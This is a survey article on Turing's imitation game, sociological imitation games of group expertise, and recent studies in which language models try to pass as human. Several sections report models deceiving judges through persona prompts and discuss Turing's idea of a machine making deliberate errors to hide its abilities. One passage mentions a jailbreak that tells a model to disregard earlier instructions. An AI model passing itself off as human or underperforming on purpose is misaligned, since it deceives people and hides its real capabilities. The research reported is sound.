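# Imitation games and Turing-test variants as probes of language model weaknesses

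## Turing's game and the test named after it

In an imitation game, a judge questions hidden respondents by text and tries to tell a real member of some group from an imitator. When the group is human beings and the imitator is a machine, the game is called a Turing test, after the British mathematician Alan Turing, who proposed it in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. Sociologists later used the format to study whether an outsider can pass as a member of a community. Researchers now play both kinds of game with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

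### The game of 1950

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) raised the question "Can machines think?" but almost immediately replaced it with a game. He thought it would be absurd to settle the question by looking at how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", because that would turn it into an opinion poll.

A man, a woman and a judge of either sex play the game. The judge cannot see the other two and knows them only as X and Y. The judge questions both and must then say which is the man and which is the woman. X and Y answer in writing, ideally by teleprinter, so that the judge cannot identify them by voice. The man is the imitator and tries to make the judge choose wrongly. The woman tries to help the judge, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. If X is the man and the judge asks about the length of X's hair, he might reply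 that it is shingled (a short women's cut) and that the longest strands are about nine inches long. The woman can insist that she is the real woman, but this doesn't help her because the man can write the same thing.

Then a machine takes the man's place, and the game goes on as before.

The written format also keeps physical traits out of the game, since a respondent may boast of strength or beauty but the judge cannot demand a demonstration. The judge may otherwise raise nearly any subject. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge (the respondent declines, saying it could never write poetry), a chess problem, and the sum of 34957 and 70764. After about thirty seconds, the respondent answers 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. Turing did not comment on the error. Later in the paper, he addressed the objection that a judge could identify a machine by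 its accuracy in arithmetic. He replied that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose, which means that an imitator may have to hide its abilities as well as its weaknesses.

Turing had already used an imitation game, with chess as its subject, in his 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery". *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) treats that report as an important source for the 1950 game.

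### The criterion and the prediction

Turing asked whether the judge would decide wrongly as often when the machine plays as when the man plays. This criterion has no fixed pass mark because the standard is how often men fool the judge in the same role, and someone has to play the man-woman game to measure that.

Some pages later, Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the respondents correctly after five minutes of questioning. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that these figures belong to a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000. People often mistake them for the test's criterion.

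A machine can fulfil Turing's prediction and still fail his criterion. Suppose judges are right in 60 games out of 100 when a man is the imitator, and in 70 out of 100 when a machine is. The machine fulfils the prediction but fails the criterion, because it fooled the judges 30 times and the men fooled them 40 times. If the men had fooled them only 20 times, the same machine would have met the criterion.

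### Two tests in one paper

Turing also restated his question, asking whether a suitably equipped computer could play the imitator's part satisfactorily, "the part of B being taken by a man". B had originally been a woman. Turing treated the two wordings as equivalent, and most readers have done the same. In *Turing's two tests for intelligence* (2000), the philosopher Susan Sterrett argued that Turing's paper contains two tests that can give different results. She named them the Original Imitation Game Test and the Standard Turing Test.

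| | Original Imitation Game Test | Standard Turing Test |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator | A man in some games, a machine in others | A machine |
| Genuine respondent | A woman | A man, or on a looser reading any human being |
| What the judge decides | Which respondent is the woman | Which respondent is the human |
| Result | The machine's success rate beside the man's | How often the judge picks out the machine |

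In the original test, a man and a machine play separate games against a woman, and each tries to pass as a woman. The man has to notice when his natural answer would give him away, hold it back, and make up a better one. Sterrett thinks this effort is what is worth measuring, and she does not think it depends on gender; another trait that shapes a person's speech as deeply might also work. In the standard test, only the machine has to pretend, while the human answers as usual.

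Twenty years later, Sterrett's *The Genius of the 'Original Imitation Game' Test* illustrated the judge's influence with an American television show, *To Tell the Truth*. A panel had to pick out the real holder of an occupation from among impostors. One impostor, posing as a sponge diver, had no idea which sea creatures endanger divers. He offered sharks and barracuda, "but nothing really", and three of the four panellists, who knew no more about sponge diving than he did, voted for him. Sterrett argues that the result of the standard test depends on how easily the judge is fooled, because the result is the judge's ability to tell human from machine. In the original test, a sharper judge is harder for both the man and the machine to fool, so the judge's skill has little effect on the comparison between them.

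Turing's original test compares the machine's success rate with a man's, which largely corrects for differences in skill between judges. But if the judge merely guesses, man and machine both succeed half the time, and if the judge never errs, both always fail. The comparison can't distinguish them in either case, so the test still needs judges who do better than chance but sometimes make mistakes.

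Her other claim is that only the original test lets a machine outdo a man. If men fool the judge in 1 per cent of their games and the machine does so in 3 per cent, the machine has done better at the same task. A machine can also win more than half of its games in the standard test. Jones and Bergen (2025) reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that judges took one model for the human in 73 per cent of games. The model probably came closer to the judges' idea of a human than the actual people did, so the result depends on the judges as much as on the model. It would be odd to conclude that the model was more human than the people it played against.

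Sterrett makes no claim about which test Turing had in mind, and she finds it plausible that by "a man" in the second wording he meant a human being of either sex. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* introduces the game directly as a contest between a person and a machine, and Jones and Bergen asked their judges which respondent was human. Without man-woman games, there is no rate to compare with for Turing's "as often", so Jones and Bergen use chance instead. A model passes their test if its win rate, the share of games in which the judge takes it for the human, is not significantly below 50 per cent.

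### Three parties or two

So far every game has had three parties, with an imitator and a genuine respondent for the judge to compare. In a two-party game, the judge questions a single respondent and says what it is. Turing also described this form, noting that examiners use it in the oral examination, or *viva voce*, to discover whether a candidate understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". He imagined an examiner questioning a machine about its own sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner then points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and the machine has to explain why that doesn't count. A stock reply might get through the first question, but each later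 question depends on the answer before it.

Two-party games are easier to organise because nobody has to find a second person for every game. Jones and Bergen (2023) gave this as a reason for using them in the public online test reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* Two-party games are probably also easier for the machine, and Jones and Bergen explain why in a later paper. A judge with only one respondent must compare it with a mental picture of how people write, whereas a judge with two has a real person for comparison. In the three-party game, the judge also knows that exactly one of the two respondents is human. A two-party judge does not know the odds, so a suspicious judge can call everyone a machine and a trusting one can call everyone human. This can greatly affect how real people are judged. In the 2023 games, judges accepted them as human only 66 per cent of the time.

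Shah, Warwick and colleagues compared the two forms at Bletchley Park in June 2012 and found that the simultaneous comparison was the stronger test. The philosopher William Rapaport partly defends the shorter form. Some complain that it lacks a control, but he replies in *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026) that it has an implicit one, because the judge compares the respondent with other people, ordinary or ideally intelligent. That is true, but this control is again only the judge's mental picture, which varies from judge to judge.

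### Language models and prompts

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Given some text, it adds a small piece that plausibly continues it, then repeats the step with the longer text. Rapaport calls this "super-autocomplete". Developers usually train the model further with feedback on its answers, which makes it more useful in conversation.

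A prompt is text given to the model along with the conversation to steer its replies. In their plainest prompt of 2025, Jones and Bergen told the model little more than that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human, along with some facts about the game and recent news. A persona prompt also tells the model what sort of person to pretend to be and how to write. Their persona that year was a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. The most successful prompt of 2023 called for someone young and sassy who types mostly in lower case, never uses a full sentence where a word or two will do, and is bad at maths. That prompt explicitly asked for the kind of weakness that Turing had illustrated with a deliberate error in addition.

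The prompt shapes every reply, so a test result applies to a combination of model and prompt. In the 2023 games, GPT-4's pass rate ranged from 6 to 50 per cent depending on the prompt.

Researchers disagree about whether such coaching is fair. According to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), deception was only a playful means to an end for Turing, and a machine qualifies for his test only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass. *Stuck in the Turing Matrix* (2026) treats the original test as clearly a game of deception. If the first view is right, a persona prompt written to fool judges breaks the rules. Turing's text only partly supports that view. He called it cheating to build the intended behaviour into a machine under the guise of teaching it, but he also allowed the computer "an appropriate programme" and expected a machine programmed for the game to make deliberate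 arithmetic mistakes.

Language models are hard to examine because they are fluent. Among people, fluency is fairly good evidence of competence, since someone who talks about a trade in the right words has usually spent time with those who practise it. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) make the similar point that coming across as a member of a community ordinarily takes tacit knowledge, which people pick up by taking part and use without having put it into words. A language model gets its fluency from text instead, and it writes in much the same plausible, assured prose whether what it says is right, wrong, or something no practitioner would say.

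Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier Turing test among rock climbers in which the model handled climbing slang and facts well but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. A judge who asked only about slang and facts would have had little basis for distinguishing it from a climber.

Many judges focus on surface features. In the 2025 games, the reasons they gave most often concerned linguistic style (27 per cent) and how the conversation went (23 per cent), far ahead of knowledge or reasoning. A persona prompt adjusts style more directly than anything else, so these judges were testing the model on what its makers had best prepared it for.

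### Verdict and diagnosis

People play imitation games either to decide whether the imitator passes or to learn what gives it away. Turing's criterion and forecast both serve the first purpose, since the criterion compares error rates and the forecast concerns an average judge. For the second purpose, the questions, the answers and the judges' reasons are much more useful than the error rate.

Segersven and Henttonen ran a Finnish-language test of a ChatGPT model in 2026. Of 36 final judgements, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided, which is about what guessing would produce, so the model passed. They could not tell from these figures whether the model had imitated well or the judges had judged badly, so they sorted all 178 rounds of question and answer by the grounds for the judge's decision. Judges who went by language, especially colloquial Finnish, were wrong more often than right.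 Those who went by what they knew of language models' abilities and limits did better, although there were only 24 such rounds and the advantage fell just short of statistical significance.

The game's setup should depend on its purpose. To test whether a model can pass among the general public, the game should use many ordinary judges under the same conditions. Their small talk is acceptable because much of the public's conversation is small talk. To diagnose a model's weaknesses, judges need to do what Rapaport, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, calls "aggressive probing" rather than "friendly conversation". A few games in which judges ask well-aimed questions and explain their verdicts in writing may then be more useful than hundreds of pleasant chats.

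A judge's verdict may not match the diagnosis of a model's weaknesses. The climbing model would have had the same trouble with fear even if no judge had asked about it. A judge may also identify a model because it spells too carefully, which is a flaw in its imitation of a person and doesn't show what the model can or cannot do.

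## Imitation games that test membership of a group

Harry Collins and Robert Evans, two sociologists at Cardiff University, adapted the imitation game to test how well one group of people understands another. All the players are human. For example, a blind judge might question a blind person and a sighted person pretending to be blind. If the judge cannot tell them apart, the sighted person must know a good deal about life without sight. If the judge can, the answers that gave the sighted person away point to what he or she doesn't know.

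Collins began running such games in the late 1980s. He tried to prove that women are better than men at catching men who pretend to be women, but he couldn't. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) give two likely reasons. Men and women know each other well enough to pretend well, so any difference would be small, and the early design was too noisy to detect a small difference. With a later design, judges of both sexes caught the pretender more often than chance would explain. Collins and Evans only started using the game to study expertise in 2004, when they already had a theory to test.

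### Doing the work and talking about it

The theory separates two abilities that usually go together. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field, such as designing the mirror suspensions for a gravitational-wave detector. Interactional expertise is the ability to talk about a field as its practitioners do, without being able to do the work.

Collins is his own main example of interactional expertise. He first interviewed gravitational-wave physicists in 1972, and for about ten years from the mid-1990s he went to nearly every conference and workshop they held. In *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) admits that he could not do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help build the apparatus. But he could talk physics with the physicists over lunch and dinner, and he believed he could make reasonable technical judgements about their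 field.

Most practitioners need interactional expertise too. A specialist on a large project does one or two jobs and has to coordinate with colleagues whose jobs they have never done. Collins and Evans therefore now use the term "special interactional experts" for people like Collins, who can speak the language of a field but don't practise it.

Both kinds of expertise depend on tacit knowledge, the unspoken knowledge that comes from taking part, such as how to ride a bicycle. Collins's favourite example from physics is a 1996 paper in which Joseph Weber, an early searcher for gravitational waves, claimed that signals he had recorded years before matched bursts of gamma rays. When Collins asked people in the community what they made of the paper, he discovered that he was the only one who had read it. Weber's credibility had fallen so low by then that his colleagues ignored what he published.

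Physicists disregarded the paper, but an outsider would have found no reason in it to do so. In 2015 it still passed the automatic screening of the website where physicists post new papers, and Collins thinks an outsider might take it for work worthy of a Nobel prize. Somebody who learned the field entirely from its journals could not know that physicists disregarded it. The example is a poor test for today's language models, because Collins has written about it so often that the story is probably in their training data. But there must be many similar judgements that nobody has written down.

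### How the game works

The judge and the genuine respondent both belong to the group, and the imitator does not. The three sit apart and communicate through linked computers. The judge writes a question, sends it to both respondents, and compares their answers before writing the next one. Judges can ask any number of questions but typically ask six to eight, according to *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021), which describes the method and proposes changes to it. At the end, judges say which respondent they think is genuine, how confident they are, and why.

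The judge has to be a member of the group because the questions come from the judge's own experience. A blind judge knows the small daily problems of living without sight and what sighted people tend to get wrong about them, while a sighted judge would have to guess at both. The judge also needs this experience to recognise which of two plausible answers no blind person would give.

Researchers also play the game with the roles reversed. In the identify condition, a blind judge compares a blind respondent with a sighted person who pretends to be blind, and researchers expect the judge to identify the imitator. In the chance condition, a sighted judge compares a sighted respondent with a blind person who pretends to be sighted, and researchers expect the judge to do no better than guess. They measure the gap between the two results because it shows which group understands the other better.

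The judges are blind people in one condition and sighted people in the other, so part of the gap could come from one group being better at judging.

### Colour blindness, perfect pitch and blindness

Collins, Evans, Rodrigo Ribeiro and Martin Hall published the first experiments of this kind in *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006). They studied colour blindness and perfect pitch, the ability to recognise a musical note without hearing another for comparison. People with either trait are a small minority living among people whose experience differs from theirs. If people learn to talk like a group by taking part in its conversations, the minority should be good at imitating the majority, who should be bad at imitating them.

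The judges could not distinguish colour-blind people from people who see colour normally. In a passage in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008), the Cardiff team explained that colour-blind people had been immersed in the language of colour perceivers all their lives. A colour-blind child hears every day that grass is green, that a red light means stop and that some colours clash, and must learn to use these words correctly to get by. By adulthood, he has learned enough of what people say about colour to answer a judge's questions as everyone around him would.

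People who see colour have no comparable education in colour blindness. Most know few colour-blind people and rarely discuss the subject with them. They might suppose, for instance, that colour-blind people see everything in black and white, and a colour-blind judge would notice the mistake at once. The 2006 paper's general finding was that judges could tell such poorly socialised imitators from real members of the group, but not well socialised ones.

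Perfect pitch is a useful second case because the minority has an extra ability instead of lacking one. People with perfect pitch have spent their lives hearing people without it talk about music, so they should find it easy to pass as "pitch-blind". A pitch-blind person who claims perfect pitch has little comparable experience to draw on. In *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, Collins (2016) leaves readers to work out which group did better, but his theory implies that it was the people with perfect pitch. A difference in perception would be hard to use as an explanation for both this result and the colour result, because the successful imitators perceive less than the people they imitate in the colour case and more in the pitch case. In both cases, they have spent their lives in the other group's company.

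A few years later the Cardiff researchers repeated the experiment with blindness. Collins puts the success rate at 86 per cent for blind people passing as sighted and 13 per cent for sighted people passing as blind.

Arsal and colleagues criticized the Cardiff researchers for treating every result as independent when some participants had played more than one role. Someone who has just been a genuine respondent may have picked up ideas for questions to ask as a judge. This overlap probably doesn't account for a gap of 86 to 13, but the games provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

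Arsal and colleagues avoided the problem in their own experiment by giving each person a single role and everyone the same question. Eight blind and eight sighted people described what goes through their minds when they cross a street, once truthfully and once while pretending to belong to the other group. New judges then read the transcripts one at a time. Some were blind, some were sighted people who seldom met blind people, and some were sighted specialists in the education and rehabilitation of the blind. Arsal and colleagues concluded that people can acquire interactional expertise through immersion in a group. Their design is easier to analyse than the Cardiff one, but the judges could not ask questions, so it gives no information about what a good question would have been.

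### Collins passes as a physicist

The best-known of the Cardiff games tested Collins himself. A gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions and emailed them to Collins and another gravitational-wave physicist. A go-between relayed the messages so nobody could see who had written what. *Another hoax in physics?* (Rivelles, 2006) records that one question was whether a spherical detector would be equally sensitive to radiation from all over the sky. Another was whether a radio wave could have the same effect as a gravitational wave on a detector whose end mirrors carried opposite electric charges.

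Nine other gravitational-wave physicists then read the completed answers, knowing that one of the two respondents was Collins. Seven said they could not tell which, and the other two mistook him for the physicist.

The rules helped Collins. The organisers banned mathematical questions, and nobody asked about personal history, such as who had supervised the respondent's PhD. The organisers also edited out obvious signs of style and told the judges to concentrate on the substance of the answers. Collins and Evans disclose all of this. Their purpose was to test whether Collins understood the physics, which a judge could not assess from his lack of a PhD supervisor. The game also differed from the usual design because the nine judges only read the answers and could not press Collins on a doubtful one.

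Two judges guessing at random would both choose Collins one time in four, so their votes are weak evidence. The seven undecided verdicts are better evidence, but Collins may have answered as well as the physicist, or the questions may have been too easy to reveal any difference between respondents. Rivelles remarked that a person who knows some physics can justify any answer, right or wrong.

Collins repeated the exercise in 2015 in a way that helps decide between these explanations. By then he was attending about one meeting a year, and he suspected his expertise had faded. Sathyprakash, a physicist at Cardiff, set eight new questions. One was what kinds of telescope astronomers should use if an alert reached them a day after the event, and another was what sources of noise a detector avoids by being underground and very cold. Collins and three gravitational-wave physicists answered the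 questions, and this time so did astronomers and social scientists. Markers read the answers in random order and scored each from one ("does not know GW physics") to four ("knows GW physics"), so the highest possible total was 32.

| Who answered | Marks from 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from 2 social scientists who knew the research | Marks from 2 other social scientists | Marks from Collins |
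|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| 3 astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 social scientists who knew the research | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The gravitational-wave physicists gave Collins a score of 25, close to their own colleagues' average of 27. The astronomers and astrophysicists scored only 19, although they worked in the same department as the physicists, heard their seminars and read some of their papers. So the 2015 questions, at least, were hard enough to distinguish a professional scientist in a neighbouring specialty from a gravitational-wave physicist.

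The third column shows the marks from two social scientists with no background in the subject. They gave everybody between 17 and 20, so their marks barely distinguished experts from bluffers. There were only two of them, but the result fits the reason for using insiders as judges. Collins later asked two physicists from a university where few people work on gravitational waves to mark the answers too, and one of them marked almost at random.

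Collins himself mistakenly marked the physicists down on the question about underground detectors because he was sure they had the reason wrong. He had learned that wind and weather move masses of air, which changes the gravitational pull on the mirrors, and that a fairly shallow tunnel is enough protection. This was the accepted view when he was spending most of his time with the physicists, but they had since decided that tiny ripples in the surface of the ground were the serious problem, and that a detector would have to go much deeper to escape them. Collins missed the change because he was no longer around when people talked about it. A language model whose training data end at a certain date could make the same kind of mistake just as confidently.

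### The cross-national project

From 2011 to 2016, the European Research Council paid about €2.26 million for a project to use the game as a kind of social survey. Cardiff University's *The Imitation Game* (2016) lists partner universities in Palermo, Granada, Wroclaw, Budapest, Rotterdam, Uppsala and Aarhus. Players used purpose-built software online. The researchers ran around 200 games at a time in various countries, on topics such as religion and sexuality, instead of testing one person. Collins explains that they took a high pass rate as a sign that the mainstream population understands a minority well.

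In the South African games, white people unexpectedly understood black people much better than black people understood white people. Others had argued that the opposite was true in the United States. Collins suggested that changing power relations might have something to do with it, but he was still working on an explanation. The result is a reason to measure which group understands the other better, rather than assume from the colour-blindness experiments that it will always be the group with less power because it has more need to.

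### The game beside the Turing test

Collins describes his method as an adaptation of the Turing test. The two differ mainly in what the organisers want to learn and in what the judge knows.

| | Sociological imitation game | Turing test |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To measure how well outsiders understand a group and find out what they miss | To decide whether a machine can pass as human |
| Judge | A member of the group | Any human being; Turing's forecast assumed an average one |
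| Genuine respondent | Another member of the same group | Any human being |
| Source of the questions | The judge's experience of belonging to the group | Whatever the judge thinks will expose a machine |
| Output | Verdicts, confidence, written reasons and transcripts; often an identification ratio (correct minus incorrect verdicts, divided by all verdicts) | How often the judge takes the machine for the human |
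| Meaning of a pass | The imitator can talk as members of the group do | The machine is as convincing as a person to judges of that kind |

A Turing test can look like a sociological imitation game in which the group is all of humanity, with the judge and the genuine respondent as members and the machine as the outsider. But being human gives the ordinary judge very little help in choosing questions, because he or she has seldom had to think about what an outsider would get wrong. Blind people have spent years explaining themselves to the sighted and know where the misunderstandings lie. Humans have had little practice explaining themselves to non-humans, none of which could answer back until recently.

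The rows on questions and output describe common practice more than fixed rules. Jones and Bergen also asked their judges for reasons, and the organiser of a Turing test could recruit judges with special knowledge. Conversely, the judges in the 2006 gravitational-wave game wrote none of its questions.

A language model can also take the outsider's place in a game about a narrower group, as in the test with rock climbers. The judge then belongs to the group, as in the sociological design, and can use that experience to choose questions. A climber will think to ask about fear, but a judge who only has to decide whether the respondent is human might not.

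A model that passes as a climber has shown only that it can talk like one in answer to one judge's questions. Another climber might have asked something it could not handle. Collins and Evans point out that most of their own results compare the pass rates of whole groups, which doesn't support definite conclusions about any single player. They don't treat failure as final either, because the game may set an impossibly high standard for a researcher who has spent only a year or two with a community. They recommend looking at which questions the researcher could not answer and whether those gaps matter for the work.

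### Talk and practical skill

Collins accepts that an imitator who passes may still be unable to do the job. He argued in 2004 that a person could learn to say everything that can be said about riding a bicycle without ever having ridden one, and he repeats in *Interactional Imogen* (2020) that nobody learns to ride by talking. But he claims that talk can give someone enough understanding of a practice to make practical judgements as sound as those of the people who do the work.

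Collins's evidence for this comes largely from watching how big science projects run. The manager of such a project has to choose between technologies without building any of them, and the scientists who will build them must respect the choice. Committees work in a similar way. When Collins sat in on high-level meetings at the US National Science Foundation, nobody there did experiments or calculations, and at most they reported the results of some. Peer reviewers, too, have rarely practised the exact techniques they are judging.

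*Spot the physicist*, a Physics World review of Collins and Evans's book *Rethinking Expertise*, objects that a single mathematical problem would have distinguished the sociologist from the physicist. Collins and Evans had defended the ban on such problems by saying that many physicists do not need mathematics in their work. The reviewer asked an experimental gravitational-wave physicist about this, and he said mathematics was central to his work. If he is typical, the ban kept the game from testing part of what physicists know.

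The reviewer also thought that a physicist from another field would referee a gravitational-wave paper better than a sociologist who had passed the game, because doing any kind of physics teaches things that talk does not. In the 2015 marks, Collins beat the astronomers and astrophysicists by six points on questions about gravitational waves, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that general scientific training matters more. But nobody in these experiments had to find an error in a manuscript, which is much harder than answering eight short questions, especially if the error is in the mathematics.

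Collins and Evans's strong interactional hypothesis goes further, holding that someone with the greatest possible interactional expertise would be indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses only language. Collins gives the example of a person who has been blind and in a wheelchair from birth and who learns about tennis entirely by talking with tennis players. In principle, this person could understand the game as well as someone who had played it for a lifetime. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus disagreed with Collins about this for more than twenty years, maintaining that nobody can understand a practice without being good at it. Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, also objected that Collins misunderstands the body's role.

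Collins and Evans did not really believe the hypothesis. They ran the games with blind people partly to find where it would fail, and were surprised when it held. Some support also comes from outside the imitation game. In *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, Barratt (2021) describes a study by Judy Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University that compared 20 people blind from birth with 19 sighted people. The researchers found that the blind participants had developed a rich understanding of colour through language alone.

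The hypothesis remains difficult to test because a defender can attribute a failure to too little time with the group, while a critic can suspect that practical experience helped someone pass. Collins and Evans concede both points and have also weakened the hypothesis to allow for conditions from birth that affect brain development.

Although none of this was an argument about language models, Collins thought that computers could not be intelligent because they could not grow up in a society and learn from its members. He did not think they needed a human body. In 2016 he still called fluent speech by computers "a distant dream". Language models have since become fluent without spending years with a group, as Collins did with the physicists, so a model's pass is not evidence that it has spent time with the group. To test whether a model has picked up what members learn from each other, a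 judge would do better to ask about something like Weber's paper before Collins had written about it.

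## How the prompt, the time limit and the human comparison affect the result

The rules of a Turing test can help or hinder a language model, just as the rules of the 2006 physics game helped Collins to pass. Two studies from early 2025 had opposite results. In one, judges decided that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was the human in nearly three-quarters of games. In the other, all but one of the participants correctly identified GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, as the machine. The studies used different models, but they also gave the models different instructions and the judges different amounts of time.

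### Jones and Bergen's five-minute games

Jones and Bergen (2026) describe three experiments in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They released the first two as a preprint in March 2025 and later added a third with longer conversations. The players in the first were 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego, who took part for course credit. The second had 158 players from Prolific, a website that pays people to participate in research. These players were on average eighteen years older than the students.

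Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human respondent. The judge had two chat windows side by side and up to five minutes to question both respondents. The software briefly delayed the model's replies, with longer delays for longer messages, because an instant answer would have revealed which respondent was the model. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes and contained eight messages.

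Jones and Bergen preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before they collected the data. Preregistration matters more than usual here because a model passes their test if judges do no better than chance, as would also happen if the judges paid no attention. To check for inattention, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that uses simple rules instead of a language model. If judges could not tell ELIZA from a human, their failure to tell another system from a human would be very weak evidence that the system imitates people well.

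The other imitators were GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each with and without a persona prompt, and an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, without one. These were their win rates:

| Imitator | Persona prompt | Students | Prolific | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | 36% |
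| ELIZA | – | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges identified ELIZA in 77 per cent of games, so most of them were paying attention. With the persona, GPT-4.5 did significantly better than chance in both groups. Without the persona, its win rate fell by half and was not significantly higher than ELIZA's in either group. In 2023, ELIZA had also done better than GPT-3.5 with every prompt that Jones and Bergen tried.

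The prompt also affected how the models compared. GPT-4.5 beat LLaMa by 17 points when both had the persona, but the two scored about the same without it. A ranking of models under a single prompt may therefore mostly show which model uses that prompt best.

The students were harder to fool than the Prolific participants. LLaMa with the persona won 65 per cent of its games on Prolific and 45 per cent among the students, a gap too large to attribute to chance. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa both passed on Prolific and failed among the students. The number of games partly explains this difference. GPT-4.5's 42 per cent on Prolific came from only 76 games, too few to distinguish it from 50 per cent. The same rate over 300 games would have been a clear failure.

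Jones and Bergen suggest that the students had more in common with one another and could ask about campus lunch spots or the latest slang. The students also asked more questions about logic and maths. But they judged better than the Prolific players with nearly every kind of question, so their choice of questions probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

Jones and Bergen chose the persona after an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models, in which this prompt, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa did best. They then tested the prompt with those two models on new judges, so the 73 per cent is not just a lucky result from the first round. But it is for the best combination they found, and an ordinary prompt would probably do worse.

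They don't think that the need for a persona prompt undermines the pass. Every AI system needs instructions, and a language model with no prompt at all would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt. These are good reasons to count the result as a pass for the model and prompt together. But the plainer prompt also included an instruction to seem human, and the model did not work out how to do so. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but may be less able to figure out what that would take. The persona games alone would not have revealed this weakness.

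### The questions that caught the models

Judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. In 19 per cent they asked whether the respondent was human. Only 12 per cent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined.

The most accurate judges were those who typed nonsense, hit keys at random or tried a jailbreak, which is a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions, for example by telling it to disregard all earlier ones. Jones and Bergen caution that few judges tried either approach, and that those who did may have been better judges anyway. Typing nonsense could plausibly work because a language model's training data contains very few conversations in which one person suddenly types gibberish, so the model has little basis for choosing a natural reply.

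Questions about human experience were among the least effective, although people often expect machines to struggle with them. A model's training data contain many descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Questions about the weather also did badly.

Judges were also right more often when they based their verdict on how a respondent handled questions, such as always asking one back, or on something the respondent did not know. One judge picked a respondent as human because it had made an error.

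### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Five minutes may be too short to expose a machine, so in their third experiment Jones and Bergen gave 205 new Prolific participants fifteen-minute games that the judges could not end early. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, and used the same persona. The median conversation now had 22 messages. GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games, LLaMa 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent.

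Both language models passed again, and Jones and Bergen conclude that time pressure did not cause the earlier passes. Their figures don't rule out that the extra time helped the judges somewhat. LLaMa's win rate of 56 per cent matches the earlier one, but the earlier figure includes the students. Among Prolific players alone, LLaMa's win rate fell from 65 to 56 per cent and ELIZA's from 27 to 17. Neither fall is statistically significant, so either could be chance. GPT-5 also won less often than GPT-4.5 had on Prolific, but both the model and the time limit had changed, so either could explain the drop.

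In the fifteen-minute games, judges who exchanged more messages did no better. This makes sense if most of the extra messages were small talk, because a longer game can help only judges who still have useful questions to ask.

### Temtsin and colleagues' opposite result

Temtsin, Proudfoot, Kaber and Bartneck argued that none of the studies claiming a pass had faithfully followed Turing's instructions. In *The Imitation Game According to Turing* (2025), they ran a three-party game with no time limit, in which GPT-4 Turbo tried to pass as human. They also ran games in which a man tried to pass as a woman, as the benchmark that Jones and Bergen's test lacks.

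*The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) reports that all but one participant identified the model, a detection rate of 97 per cent. That rate would imply between 29 and 40 judgements. The study is small, but even one mistake in 29 would be very unlikely if the model's true win rate were near 50 per cent.

The man-woman games bring the study closer to Turing's criterion, but the men had to pass as women, while the machine only had to pass as human. Sterrett's original test requires both to attempt the same task. The machine succeeded about 3 per cent of the time, so it could have matched the men only if the judges had caught nearly all of them too.

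| | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Jones and Bergen | Jones and Bergen | Jones and Bergen | Temtsin and colleagues |
| Jones and Bergen's 2025 persona | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Time | Up to 5 minutes | 15 minutes | Up to 5 minutes | No limit |
| Judgements | 254 | 150 | 125 | About 29 to 40 |
| Bonus for a correct verdict | No | No | No | No |
| Judge chose the machine | 73% | 59% | 21% | About 3% |

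Rahimov and colleagues take the high detection rate as evidence that longer conversations help judges. They may be right, but none of their games had a time limit, so they had no short games for comparison. The third column suggests that time was not the main reason. GPT-4o is slightly newer than GPT-4 Turbo, and without a persona it lost 79 per cent of its games in five minutes or less. Most of the gap between 73 per cent and 3 per cent therefore appears within Jones and Bergen's study, where the time limit was the same throughout.

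An experiment by Restrepo Echavarría, which Rahimov and colleagues also describe, supports this. Judges questioned ChatGPT-4 over WhatsApp for about seven minutes and identified it in nine out of ten games. Ten games is a very small sample, but judges guessing at random would do that well only about 1% of the time.

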